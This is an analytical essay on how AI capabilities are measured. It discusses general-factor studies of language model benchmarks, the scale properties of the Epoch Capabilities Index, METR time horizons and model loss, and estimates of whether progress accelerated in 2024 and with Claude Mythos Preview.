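*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding up the points also lets strength in one ability make up for the complete absence of another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that cannot retain anything new between sessions should count as generally intelligent. Multiplying the ten scores instead would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero, showing no progress between them. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They say that other weights could be reasonable, that a system with 90 points and no long-term storage would have a form of amnesia, and that researchers should report the whole profile alongside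 the total.

Researchers also disagree about whether help from outside the model should count. Hendrycks and colleagues regard search tools and very long prompts as workarounds that hide a weak memory. Krakauer thinks that testing a model without its usual tools is like measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write. Two careful testers could therefore give the same model quite different memory scores.

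### A common factor among language models

Ilić and Gignac looked for a general factor in the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. The results were public on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. Both figures are higher than is usual for people. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on the factor, with a correlation of 0.54.

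Some of the difference from human results comes from the tests. Tests for people are short because people get tired, and short tests give noisier scores that correlate less. When Ilić and Gignac used only the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation fell to 0.63. None of the 12 tests covered spatial ability, and a narrow set of tests makes a common factor look stronger. The three tests of specialised knowledge correlated at 0.98 or more, so they were practically the same test counted three times.

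The structure beneath the general factor did not match the one found in humans. Ilić and Gignac had expected four groups of abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, but that model gave impossible results. A single-factor model fitted poorly. They got an acceptable fit only by adding a second factor for knowledge and reading, and three links between pairs of tests.

The correlations could also arise because newer models are better at nearly everything, which would make scores rise together even if nothing else connected them. Krakauer tested this on 19 models with results on five benchmarks. One component captured 90% of the variation in their scores. He then subtracted the part of each score that the model's release date would predict, and one component still captured 77% of the remaining variation. So a model ahead of its contemporaries on one of these tests is usually ahead on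 the others.

Krakauer believes the common factor has weakened as developers have specialised. It accounted for 92% of the variation among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven models from the following six months. Seven models in each period are too few to establish a trend. A possible second factor, which separates difficult reasoning from recall, was no stronger than chance could produce.

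He also sees trade-offs beneath the general factor, for example between knowledge and coding. When he removed the main component, seven of the ten correlations among the five benchmarks turned negative, and the average was −0.24. But most of this follows mathematically from removing the component. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in it, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero. A model that is above average on some benchmarks must then be below average on others, and the correlations must average about −1/4 even if no trade-off exists. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics correlated with advanced science questions (0.59), and primary-school word problems correlated with short programming tasks (0.53).

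Other analyses find that a few numbers describe language models fairly well. Ruan and colleagues summarised each model's benchmark results in three numbers. The research organisation Epoch AI uses only one, its Capabilities Index, which it estimates from many benchmarks. It also calculates separate versions for software engineering and mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Anthropic's Claude have done better on software than their overall score would suggest, and worse on mathematics. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since it was less than one point for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

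This unevenness is compatible with a strong general factor. A model can lead its rivals on every benchmark, but by more on software than on mathematics. But the specialised score is the better guide for choosing between models for a particular job.

### Comparing models with people

The factor found among models may not be a scale that also applies to people.

| | Knowledge test | Spatial test |
|---|---|---|
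| Model 1 | 30 | 5 |
| Model 2 | 60 | 10 |
| Model 3 | 90 | 15 |
| Person | 60 | 95 |

The two scores are perfectly correlated across the three models, so one number is enough to give both of a model's scores. But no value of that number fits the person, who equals Model 2 on one test and is far ahead of every model on the other. Studying more models of the same kind could not reveal this.

AI models resemble each other for reasons that do not apply to people. Krakauer notes that developers build each model to improve on the last, train on overlapping internet text, and work to raise scores on benchmarks they already know. A general factor in models' scores could reflect this shared history more than a shared capacity for thought. Epoch AI notes a related limit of the ECI, which depends on how hard tasks are for AI systems on average, not for people. A general factor is therefore good evidence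 that some models are more capable than others across a range of tests, but weak evidence about how any model compares with a person.

The usual word for an uneven profile of abilities is "jagged". In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes that one skill often predicts similar skills in people, but AI systems can do very well on one problem and fail on another that looks almost the same. For example, researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to word problems, such as that five of the kiwis a boy picked were smaller than average. Every model they tested did substantially worse than on the original problems. Newer models may not have this weakness, but the general point does not depend on this example.

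Mitchell's claim is compatible with the high correlations that Ilić and Gignac found. They compared averages over whole tests and found that a model with a higher average on one test usually has a higher average on another. Mitchell's claim is about which problems a given model will get right. Every model could do worse on the version with small kiwis, and the models' averages on different tests would still correlate.

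Jaggedness also undermines tests designed for people. These tests rest on unstated assumptions, such as that the person taking them has not memorised much of the internet. A high mark in a bar exam suggests that a human candidate can do other things a lawyer needs to do, because those skills tend to go together in people. The same mark is much weaker evidence that a language model can do them.

### Strange intelligence

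The most direct argument against a single scale comes from two philosophers. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, build on Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" systems, which far exceed people in some areas and fall far below them in others. Schneider doubts that AI will pass through a stage of being like a normal human on its way to superintelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and question the scale itself. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

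1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general the wider the range of goals and environments.
2. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and any way of classifying and weighting them is partly arbitrary.
3. Where different abilities correlate weakly, a single number throws away most of the information about them.
4. AI systems have a different architecture and history from people, so their strengths and weaknesses will probably combine in unfamiliar ways.

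They conclude that no single scale of intelligence is better than all its rivals. If one formula gives a system a score of 3.56, another that is about equally plausible will give it a very different score. They call AI "strange" intelligence, as opposed to "familiar" intelligence, which works like ours.

A single absurd mistake therefore does not show that a system lacks general intelligence. Optical illusions fool people, but nobody concludes that people are unintelligent. Likewise, a high IQ test score does not show that a system has the other abilities that usually come with such a score in humans.

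The second premise is well supported, since Leike and Hutter proved a version of it for the most ambitious attempt at a universal scale. The third is an empirical claim. Abilities are strongly correlated across language models, so a single score loses much less information about them than about a mixed group of models, people and octopuses.

The argument also allows some comparisons without weights. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' abilities, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a chess program is narrower than a person by almost any plausible standard. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as greatly exceeding people in virtually all domains of interest, and a system that did so would be ahead under almost any weighting of those domains. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as human and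 AI architectures differ, but the argument about weights does not establish that prediction.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued publicly about the same issue in December 2025. LeCun said that general intelligence does not exist, because human intelligence is highly specialised. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but said that brains and AI models can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun answered that they disagreed largely about vocabulary, and that being able to solve a problem in principle means little if the solution is hopelessly inefficient.

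LeCun was probably right that much of their disagreement was about words. Both men accept that people are good at some kinds of problem and bad at others. But the sense of "general" that Hassabis defends is little use for forecasting. If brains and current AI models can both in principle learn anything computable, that property can't show which is ahead, or by how much.

### Measuring generality instead

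Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose that researchers measure generality instead of intelligence. They compared language models' results on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles based on Chollet's ideas, with people's preferences between the models' answers, and found that the two often did not match. They also separate three assumptions behind intelligence tests: that a good system should handle many tasks, that a fixed set of tasks can represent what matters, and that a real property called intelligence explains success. They think only the first is needed.

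They illustrate this with three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One trains for all three sports. Another assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and her robot fails at polo. The third looks for a general "athletic intelligence", but the sports make incompatible demands and no single quantity covers them. The story makes the proposal easy to grasp, but it is circular, because the dispute is about whether one underlying quantity could serve several tasks.

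Dhar and colleagues define generality as average performance over a range of tasks:

$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}\,[f_M(t)]$$

Here $f_M(t)$ is how well model $M$ does on task $t$, and $Q$ is the probability of drawing each task. This removes the need to assume a hidden property, but the probabilities in $Q$ act as weights, like those in the example with agents A and B. A is more general if the first task comes up 70% of the time, but B is more general if it comes up 30% of the time.

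A model that fails only on trivial tasks can have the same average as one that fails only on the hardest, so they also measure how a model's successes are spread over tasks of increasing difficulty, and take the inverse of the spread as a second measure of generality. This rewards a model for succeeding consistently up to some level of difficulty and failing above it. But the formula also favours weak models. Suppose one model solves every task up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder, while another solves every task up to difficulty 4. The first gets a generality of 1.22 and the second 0.43, although the second can do everything the first can and more. A forecaster could use this measure to judge how consistent a model is, but would need a separate one to judge how difficult a task it can manage.

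## Why the shape of progress depends on the unit of measurement

Two people can accept the same test results but disagree about whether AI progress is speeding up, because they plot the results in different units. One common chart shows the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which has risen in a nearly straight line. Another shows how long a task leading models can finish, and it curves steeply upwards. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that these are essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis, and that neither axis measures ability itself.

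### Order, distance and ratio

An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race, where the runner-up may be a second or an hour behind the winner. On an interval scale, equal differences in the number mean equal differences in the quantity measured. Celsius is an interval scale, since going from 20 to 30 degrees is the same increase as going from 30 to 40. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so doubling the number doubles the quantity. Length and temperature in kelvins are measured on ratio scales, but Celsius is not a ratio scale, so 2 °C is not twice as hot as 1 °C.

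Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by one constant and adding another, which never changes which of two gaps is larger. An ordinal scale allows any conversion that keeps the order, including taking logarithms, and these can change which gap is larger. If three models come out a year apart and are scored on an ordinal scale, taking logarithms of their scores can change which of the two yearly gains is larger.

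| | First model | Second model | Third model | First gain | Second gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 10 | 20 | 35 | 10 | 15 |
| Logarithm of the score | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.54 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

Both rows rank the models in the same order, but progress speeds up in the first row and slows down in the second. "Accelerating", "slowing" and "a big leap" all compare one gap with another, so they need at least an interval scale, while "twice as capable" needs a ratio scale.

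A benchmark score is on a ratio scale, but only as a count of correct answers. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test has 50% more right answers than someone who gets 4, but is not 50% better at maths. Lewis points out that the value of a gain can also depend on the job. An autopilot that gives the right control inputs 99% of the time is useless, so nearly all the value comes from the last fraction of a percent of accuracy. But a system that made scientific breakthroughs in just 1% of its attempts would be extremely valuable.

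People can compare some gaps without an exact unit. Most would agree that the United States is closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is, though nobody can put a sound number on either gap. Similarly, people can recognise a very large leap in AI ability, but they can't judge whether one model's gain was 1.5 times another's. Claims about acceleration often rest on differences of that size.

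### How the index sets its distances

Most benchmarks saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, so no single test covers both old and new models. The index links many tests together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which they first applied to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assume that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

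$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is the steepness of the benchmark's curve. A computer finds the values that best fit all the scores at once. Two models that took different tests can still be compared if other models took both tests.

With $\alpha = 1$, the formula turns differences between capability and difficulty into these scores:

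| Capability minus difficulty | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

If one model scores 27% and another 88%, they are three units apart. That distance is entirely a result of choosing the S-shaped logistic curve, σ, to convert scores into units. On this curve, a rise from 27% to 50% and a rise from 88% to 95% are each one unit. If the score instead rose in a straight line between 0 and 100%, the first gain would be more than three times the second.

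Ho and colleagues tried the straight line, and it fitted the data as well as the logistic curve, explaining 86.8% of the variation in scores compared with 86.4%. So the results do not show which set of distances is right. In principle, results can decide between curves. Chess organisations, for example, changed the curve in the Elo rating system to one that better matched how often weaker players won. But AI benchmark results near 0% and 100%, where the candidate curves differ most, are too noisy to settle the matter.

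This problem matters less for the overall trend than for small gaps. The fit has to match many overlapping benchmarks, and Lewis accepts that another reasonable curve would leave the broad picture much the same. He finds a correlation of about 0.97 between models' index values and their rank order.

The index's zero and the size of its unit are also arbitrary, but changing them, like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, doesn't affect the relative distances between scores. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its steepness to 1, which gave GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

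The distances can conflict with people's impressions of progress. When Ho and colleagues included models from before 2023, GPT-4 came out 0.61 units above GPT-3, and GPT-5 0.99 units above GPT-4, but many people had thought the earlier jump was bigger. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the second jump less noticeable, or that the estimates for early models are unreliable because there are few scores for them. Lewis argues that the distances come from the modelling assumptions, so there was no reason to expect them to match impressions. This evidence can't settle the disagreement, because nobody has an independent measure of the size of either jump.

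### When the tests change along with the models

Benchmark designers, as well as model developers, influence the index. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that when a test's questions are all about equally hard, scores change sharply with progress near that level of difficulty and barely change elsewhere. When the questions vary widely in difficulty, scores change more gradually over a wider range of ability. The steepness α captures this difference. A model whose score rises from 27% to 73% has gained two units if α is 1, but only one if α is 2.

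If AI progress slowed while designers packed their questions into narrower bands of difficulty, models' scores on each new test could still rise as fast as before. The index can distinguish this from steady progress because it estimates the steepness of each benchmark's curve separately, but only by assuming that all the curves have the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. Lewis considers this assumption doubtful. If the curves could differ in shape, the results would determine the models' order but not the distances between them.

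Changing the mix of subjects in an index can have a similar effect. Suppose models gain two units a year in coding and one unit a year in translation. An index that weights the two equally rises by 1.5 units a year. If designers then add coding tests until coding makes up 80% of the index, it rises by 1.8 units a year, even though models are improving no faster at either skill.

Lewis finds that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards are, on average, about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. He thinks the newer benchmarks may favour the strengths of the newer models, which would help explain the disputed acceleration of 2024. But he admits that the same pattern would appear if the index had correctly allowed for steeper benchmarks, so his finding doesn't show that the change in benchmarks distorted the result.

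Ho and colleagues checked their index by removing benchmarks at random in 100 trials. In 95% of the trials, the leading models' estimated gain was between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, close to the original 0.55. This is good evidence that the trend doesn't depend on a handful of tests. The check doesn't rule out Lewis's objection, though, because a random selection would still contain the same shift towards reasoning and coding. Ho and colleagues also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence, even though the models' answers would be the same.

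Noise also makes it hard to tell whether progress is accelerating. When Ho and colleagues simulated progress at a constant rate, their method for detecting accelerations wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average. They recommend using the method alongside other evidence to decide what to investigate.

### One record, two curves

The second chart, in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, uses time as its unit. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, records how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. If $h$ is the horizon and $t$ is the time a person needs, the chance of success is

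$$P = \sigma(\alpha(\log h - \log t))$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and natural logarithms, the odds of success are $h/t$. A model with a one-hour horizon has odds of 4 to 1 on a 15-minute task, an 80% chance of success. On a four-hour task its odds are 1 to 4, a 20% chance.

This is the index equation again, with log h as the model's ability and log t as the task's difficulty. But the index has to infer difficulty from the models' scores, while METR measures it with a clock. Time has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one horizon is twice another. The estimates also seem fairly robust to a change of tasks. When METR enlarged its task set and recalculated the horizons of 14 models for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the new values generally fell within the old margins of error.

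Since ability enters the equation as a logarithm, adding a fixed amount to it multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. Ho and colleagues compared the two measures directly. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both an index value and a horizon, and tested it on the rest. The result, with the horizon in minutes, was

$$h = \exp(3.69\,C - 4.58)$$

A model that gained 0.55 units a year, the rate they estimated for the frontier, would follow this path:

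| Year | Index value | Horizon | Gain in horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 2.6 minutes | |
| 1 | 2.05 | 20 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 2 | 2.60 | 2.5 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 3 | 3.15 | 19 hours | 16.6 hours |

The index column grows linearly and the horizon column grows exponentially, but they contain the same information. At this rate, the horizon doubles about every four months. (Ho and colleagues give five months in their main text, but their calculation in a footnote gives four.) The fit is good, with an $R^2$ of 0.85, but not exact, so a model's index value gives only a rough estimate of its horizon.

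Specialists in educational testing are used to switching between exponential and straight-line descriptions of the same students. *The Five 'S's to Rasch Measurement* explains that a test model can express a student's chance of passing either as odds, which grow exponentially, or as the logarithm of the odds, which grows in a straight line.

The choice of unit does not affect forecasts of particular results either. Extending the straight line in the table by a year and converting the answer into hours gives the same horizon as extending the exponential curve by a year. The choice matters when people describe the trend as steady or explosive.

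### Reading a horizon as an amount of ability

If ability were proportional to the horizon, exponential growth in the horizon would mean exponential growth in ability. Lewis tests this idea on two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. The 426-minute gain is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so proportionality would mean that one update added more ability than all earlier progress in AI combined.

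Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend, and estimates this high on the scale are very uncertain. If METR instead uses the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, the gain from the same update is only about 40% of all earlier growth. But the difficulty doesn't depend on this pair, because if a quantity doubles every six months, its growth over the latest seven months is always greater than all its earlier growth. On a logarithmic scale, however, going from 293 to 719 minutes is 1.3 doublings, compared with 8.2 for going from one minute to 293.

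This argument shows that the literal reading clashes with how people normally talk about ability, but it does not prove the reading false. Lewis considers the possibility that time is the right measure and that human intuition compresses large differences, as the eye does with brightness. If so, the same standard must apply to people. A child who progresses from times tables to a doctorate in mathematics would have become many thousands of times more able, and an AI system could be 1,000 times better than an average physicist and still be nowhere near discovering general relativity.

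Lewis suggests that the exponential curve comes from how people work. As tasks get harder for someone, the time they take tends to grow exponentially, and a more able person finishes the same tasks in a fraction of the time. METR found that its own engineers did certain maintenance tasks on its code about ten times faster than the people it hired to set the baseline times. If Lewis is right, steady gains in a model's ability would produce exponential gains in its horizon, and the length of "a two-hour task" would depend on who does it. But using faster people to set the baselines would shrink every horizon by roughly the same factor, so it would change the horizons much more than their doubling time.

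The fitted curve can also give a model a lower rating for being more reliable. Lewis reports that changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its estimated horizon by about 25%, because the best-fitting curve becomes steeper and crosses the 50% line sooner. The S-shaped curve is also a less suitable fit when tests are too easy. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, which measures how well OpenAI's model works without writing out its reasoning, ran into this problem because Astra got at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks.

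### Prediction error as a unit

A model's loss avoids some of these problems because it requires no human baseline and no assumption about how hard each benchmark is. It is a sound ratio scale for prediction error, with zero meaning perfect prediction, but that doesn't make it a scale of ability. Lewis compares it to reaction time, which correlates with intelligence in people, although someone who reacts twice as fast is not twice as intelligent.

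In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed how the loss of its models had changed since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use loss to compare models and agree on limits to development. On OpenAI's internal code, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began producing what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, and can be thought of as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. It fell from 2.7 to 2.1 as the loss fell from 0.99 to 0.76.

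Pachocki acknowledges that no one knows the floor, the loss that would remain even with the best possible predictions. He expects that as models approach it, smaller reductions in loss will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. If so, equal reductions in loss would not mean equal gains in intelligence.

We can allow for a floor by subtracting it from the loss and taking the logarithm of what is left. Under the scaling laws, this logarithm falls by the same amount each time scale is multiplied by the same factor. The next table uses hypothetical floors to compare the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 with the improvement from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76.

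| How to measure the improvement | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the later model | Second gain divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in loss | 0.08 | 0.15 | 1.9 |
| Fall in the logarithm, with a floor of 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 2.3 |
| Fall in the logarithm, with a floor of 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 3.2 |

The later gain is always larger, but its relative size depends on a number that nobody has measured.

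Loss also gives a different history from the index. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary on the disclosure, notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, and then fell quickly in 2026. Yet the index puts GPT-5 a full unit above GPT-4. The mismatch is probably mainly because loss measures only the first stage of training. After that stage, developers made large gains by teaching models to reason step by step, and Pachocki accepts that these gains do not lower the loss. OpenAI's loss is therefore a poor guide to what its models could do from 2023 to 2025.

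A change of tokens could also explain part of the flat stretch. OpenAI's newer models may divide text differently from GPT-4, and one concern in the commentary is that the chart doesn't correct for this. Suppose one model splits a passage of 1,000 bytes into 250 tokens with a loss of 0.90 each, and another splits it into 200 tokens with a loss of 1.125 each. The second model looks worse, but the total loss is 225 in both cases, so they predict the passage equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes removes the problem. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested such a measure for comparing companies. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, which had a loss of 0.819, could be compared directly with OpenAI's models because it used the same tokens and was tested on the same code.

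PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that, according to researchers at Google DeepMind, a low perplexity score does not prove that a model is accurate. Pachocki writes that it was not clear in advance what models would be able to do at each level of loss, and he expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 without knowing what they will be. A limit based on loss could still work as a warning line, since loss would only need to rank models by capability.

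### What would make a unit sound

Epoch AI calls the ECI scale linear, which in theory means that going from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as going from 140 to 150. It also warns that other things people care about need not rise in a straight line with the index. This is a reasonable description of what the index is for, but it relies on a judgment of what is "impressive", where physics would use an independent measurement. The index is better supported as a summary that helps to predict other results, since it predicted time horizons better than the typical single benchmark did.

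A different advantage of time horizons is that people already know what an hour of work is. Learning that a model completes half of all two-hour programming tasks is much more useful to a manager than learning that it gained five points on an index. Since employers pay for labour by the hour, horizon length may also track economic usefulness better than it tracks intelligence. Still, a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day's work at an office, where tasks are less clearly defined than METR's. Reliability also matters, since by the equation with $\alpha = 1$, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 36 seconds.

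Temperature is the most hopeful precedent. Early thermometers had some of the same faults as benchmarks. Mercury freezes and alcohol boils within the range that people wanted to measure, and because the two liquids expand differently, thermometers that agreed at two fixed points could disagree in between. Scientists gradually improved their instruments and theories together, until thermodynamics gave them a scale that did not depend on any particular liquid. The largest share of heat that an engine can turn into work depends only on the ratio of the two temperatures it runs between, measured in kelvins. An engine running between 600 K and 300 K can convert at most half, and so can one running between 400 K and 200 K.

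A commenter on Lewis's essay objected that even kelvins are a choice, since someone could treat the step from 10 K to 100 K as equal to the step from 100 K to 1,000 K. That is true, and physicists could rewrite every law using the logarithm of temperature without making a false prediction. They prefer kelvins because many separate laws, about engines, gases and radiation, are simple in that unit. AI measures don't agree in this way. Over the same few years, the index rose in a roughly straight line, the horizon grew exponentially, and OpenAI's loss stayed almost flat and then fell.

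Lewis thinks the measurement of AI could develop as the measurement of temperature did, and that the scaling laws are regular enough to be a possible starting point. Researchers can also test models far more thoroughly than people, because models do not get tired and can be reset. But he expects AI to be harder to measure than temperature was, because it has few fixed points like the freezing and boiling of water, and test designers keep changing the tests to suit the latest models.

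## What the record of leading models shows

### Measuring a jump in time

A forecaster can measure the size of a discontinuity by how many years it is ahead of the earlier trend, which doesn't require a perfect unit of ability. AI Impacts, a research group, used this measure in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) to look for jumps in past technologies. It treated an advance as substantial if it came more than ten years ahead of the trend, and as large if more than a century ahead.

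Across 37 trends, AI Impacts found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. They include the first nuclear weapons, which released far more energy per gram than earlier explosives, and the first transatlantic telegraph. But AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so this rate overstates how common such jumps are in technology generally.

No AI model has come close to this standard. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) have recently risen by about 14 points a year, so a model ten years ahead of the trend would be 140 points above it. StableLM, a weak model from April 2023, scores 54, and the record as of November 2026 is 174, a difference of only 120 points.

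But the standard is harder to meet in a fast-moving field. If a technology improves by 2% a year, an advance that comes ten years early is 22% better than expected. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, a model that comes only seven months early can complete tasks 3.4 times as long as expected. Which is the bigger surprise depends on whether someone cares about the size of the gain or the lost warning time, and people who have to prepare for new abilities mostly need the time.

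### The change of slope in 2024

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI calculates that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

The release also brought a jump. The best earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had scored 130.0 in June 2024. At 6 points a year, the best score would have reached about 131.4 by mid-September, but o1-mini scored 136.6, about ten months ahead of the trend. The 90% interval for its score, 133.0 to 138.0, corresponds to a lead of three to thirteen months.

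The estimate doubles if the baseline is the period from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best score rose by only 3 points a year in that period, and on that trend o1-mini was two years early. The rate of 6 points a year is higher because it also covers models without reasoning released after June 2024, which improved quickly. The best score among models without reasoning rose by 0.3 points in the year to February 2024 and by 11 in the following year, so part of the acceleration happened outside reasoning models.

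The slow year may also reflect the size of GPT-4's gain more than the pace of the field. GPT-4 scored 13 points higher than a version of GPT-3.5 from June 2023, and no other model in Epoch AI's data beat it until February 2024. A trend that starts just after such a large gain will look slow and make the period after it look fast.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning programming. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results and checked how well each predicted the next six months. The curves ranged from a single straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date.

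On the first three measures, the best forecasts came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend upwards also predicted well, so the results show that progress sped up but not exactly how. On WeirdML V2, one straight line for all models predicted best.

Developments other than reasoning could also explain the acceleration. Over the same few months, developers began to use more computation when models answer questions and more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Epoch AI suggests that the acceleration may not appear in WeirdML V2 results because the benchmark gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not trained for. But Epoch AI has only about a year of WeirdML V2 results from before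 reasoning models, so it could have overlooked a change of slope.

Some of the acceleration could come from the steeper benchmarks released since 2024, which separate models of similar ability more finely. If the ECI didn't adjust for the 1.5-fold difference that Lewis found, it would overstate recent gains by half and turn a true rate of 6 points a year into 9, still well short of 14. Steeper benchmarks also can't explain why METR's horizons accelerated, because METR measures those in human working time.

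The objection still holds in a narrower form, because the three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. These measures are good evidence that progress sped up in those subjects in 2024, but they don't show that it sped up as much elsewhere.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations. Anthropic tracks its own models on a version of the ECI that includes internal benchmarks, and Mythos Preview scored well above the earlier trend. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports Anthropic's estimates of how much faster scores were rising. These estimates depend on the starting point chosen for the faster period.

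| Faster period begins with | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The two ratios differ so much because they measure the same jump over different lengths of time. A gain of 8 points is a rate of 24 points a year if it takes four months, and 48 if it takes two. The ratio therefore depends heavily on when the previous model came out.

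The number of months a model is ahead of trend is a more stable measure. Forecasting AI Futures estimates scores of about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview from Anthropic's graph. At the earlier rate, scores would have risen 2.6 points in two months, so Mythos Preview was about 5.4 points above the trend line, or four months ahead. Anthropic's slope of 67.4 implies a larger gain of about 11 points, which would put the model six to seven months ahead. The two estimates differ, but both put the lead well under a year.

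This lead is over Anthropic's own earlier models. To compare Mythos Preview with the whole industry, we can fit a line to the 13 reasoning models that set records on Epoch AI's public index between September 2024 and June 2026. The line rises 14.2 points a year and reaches 159.5 on the day of the announcement. If Mythos Preview had beaten Opus 4.6 by the same 8 points on the public index, it would have scored about 163, which is only three months ahead of the industry trend. This is a rough estimate, because the two indices use different benchmarks.

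The technologist Ramez Naam also converted Anthropic's scores to the public scale, reportedly with help from Claude Opus, and found a less impressive jump. Forecasting AI Futures did not check his analysis but noted that at least one of the older scores didn't match Epoch AI's figure.

Later public releases support the smaller estimate. GPT-5.5 Pro came out 16 days after Mythos Preview and scored 161.7. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its next Mythos model with added safeguards. It scored 162.5, half a point above the industry line, or about two weeks ahead.

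Claude Opus 4.7 followed Mythos Preview by nine days and returned to Anthropic's earlier trend. The two models probably belong to different product lines, so this may not mean that Mythos Preview was a fluke. Leaked information described Mythos Preview as the start of a larger and more capable tier than Opus. If so, Anthropic had pushed one model further than usual, and Opus 4.7's return to trend would not help predict how capable the next Mythos model will be.

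Inferring a new rate of progress from one release also leads to extreme forecasts. Forecasting AI Futures calculated what would happen if time horizons doubled every month after Mythos Preview. At that rate, by the end of 2026 AI models would complete half of all tasks that take a person about 11,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The article called this unlikely and Mythos Preview probably an outlier.

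### A larger lead in cybersecurity

Mythos Preview was further ahead at attacking software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index and compared the model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

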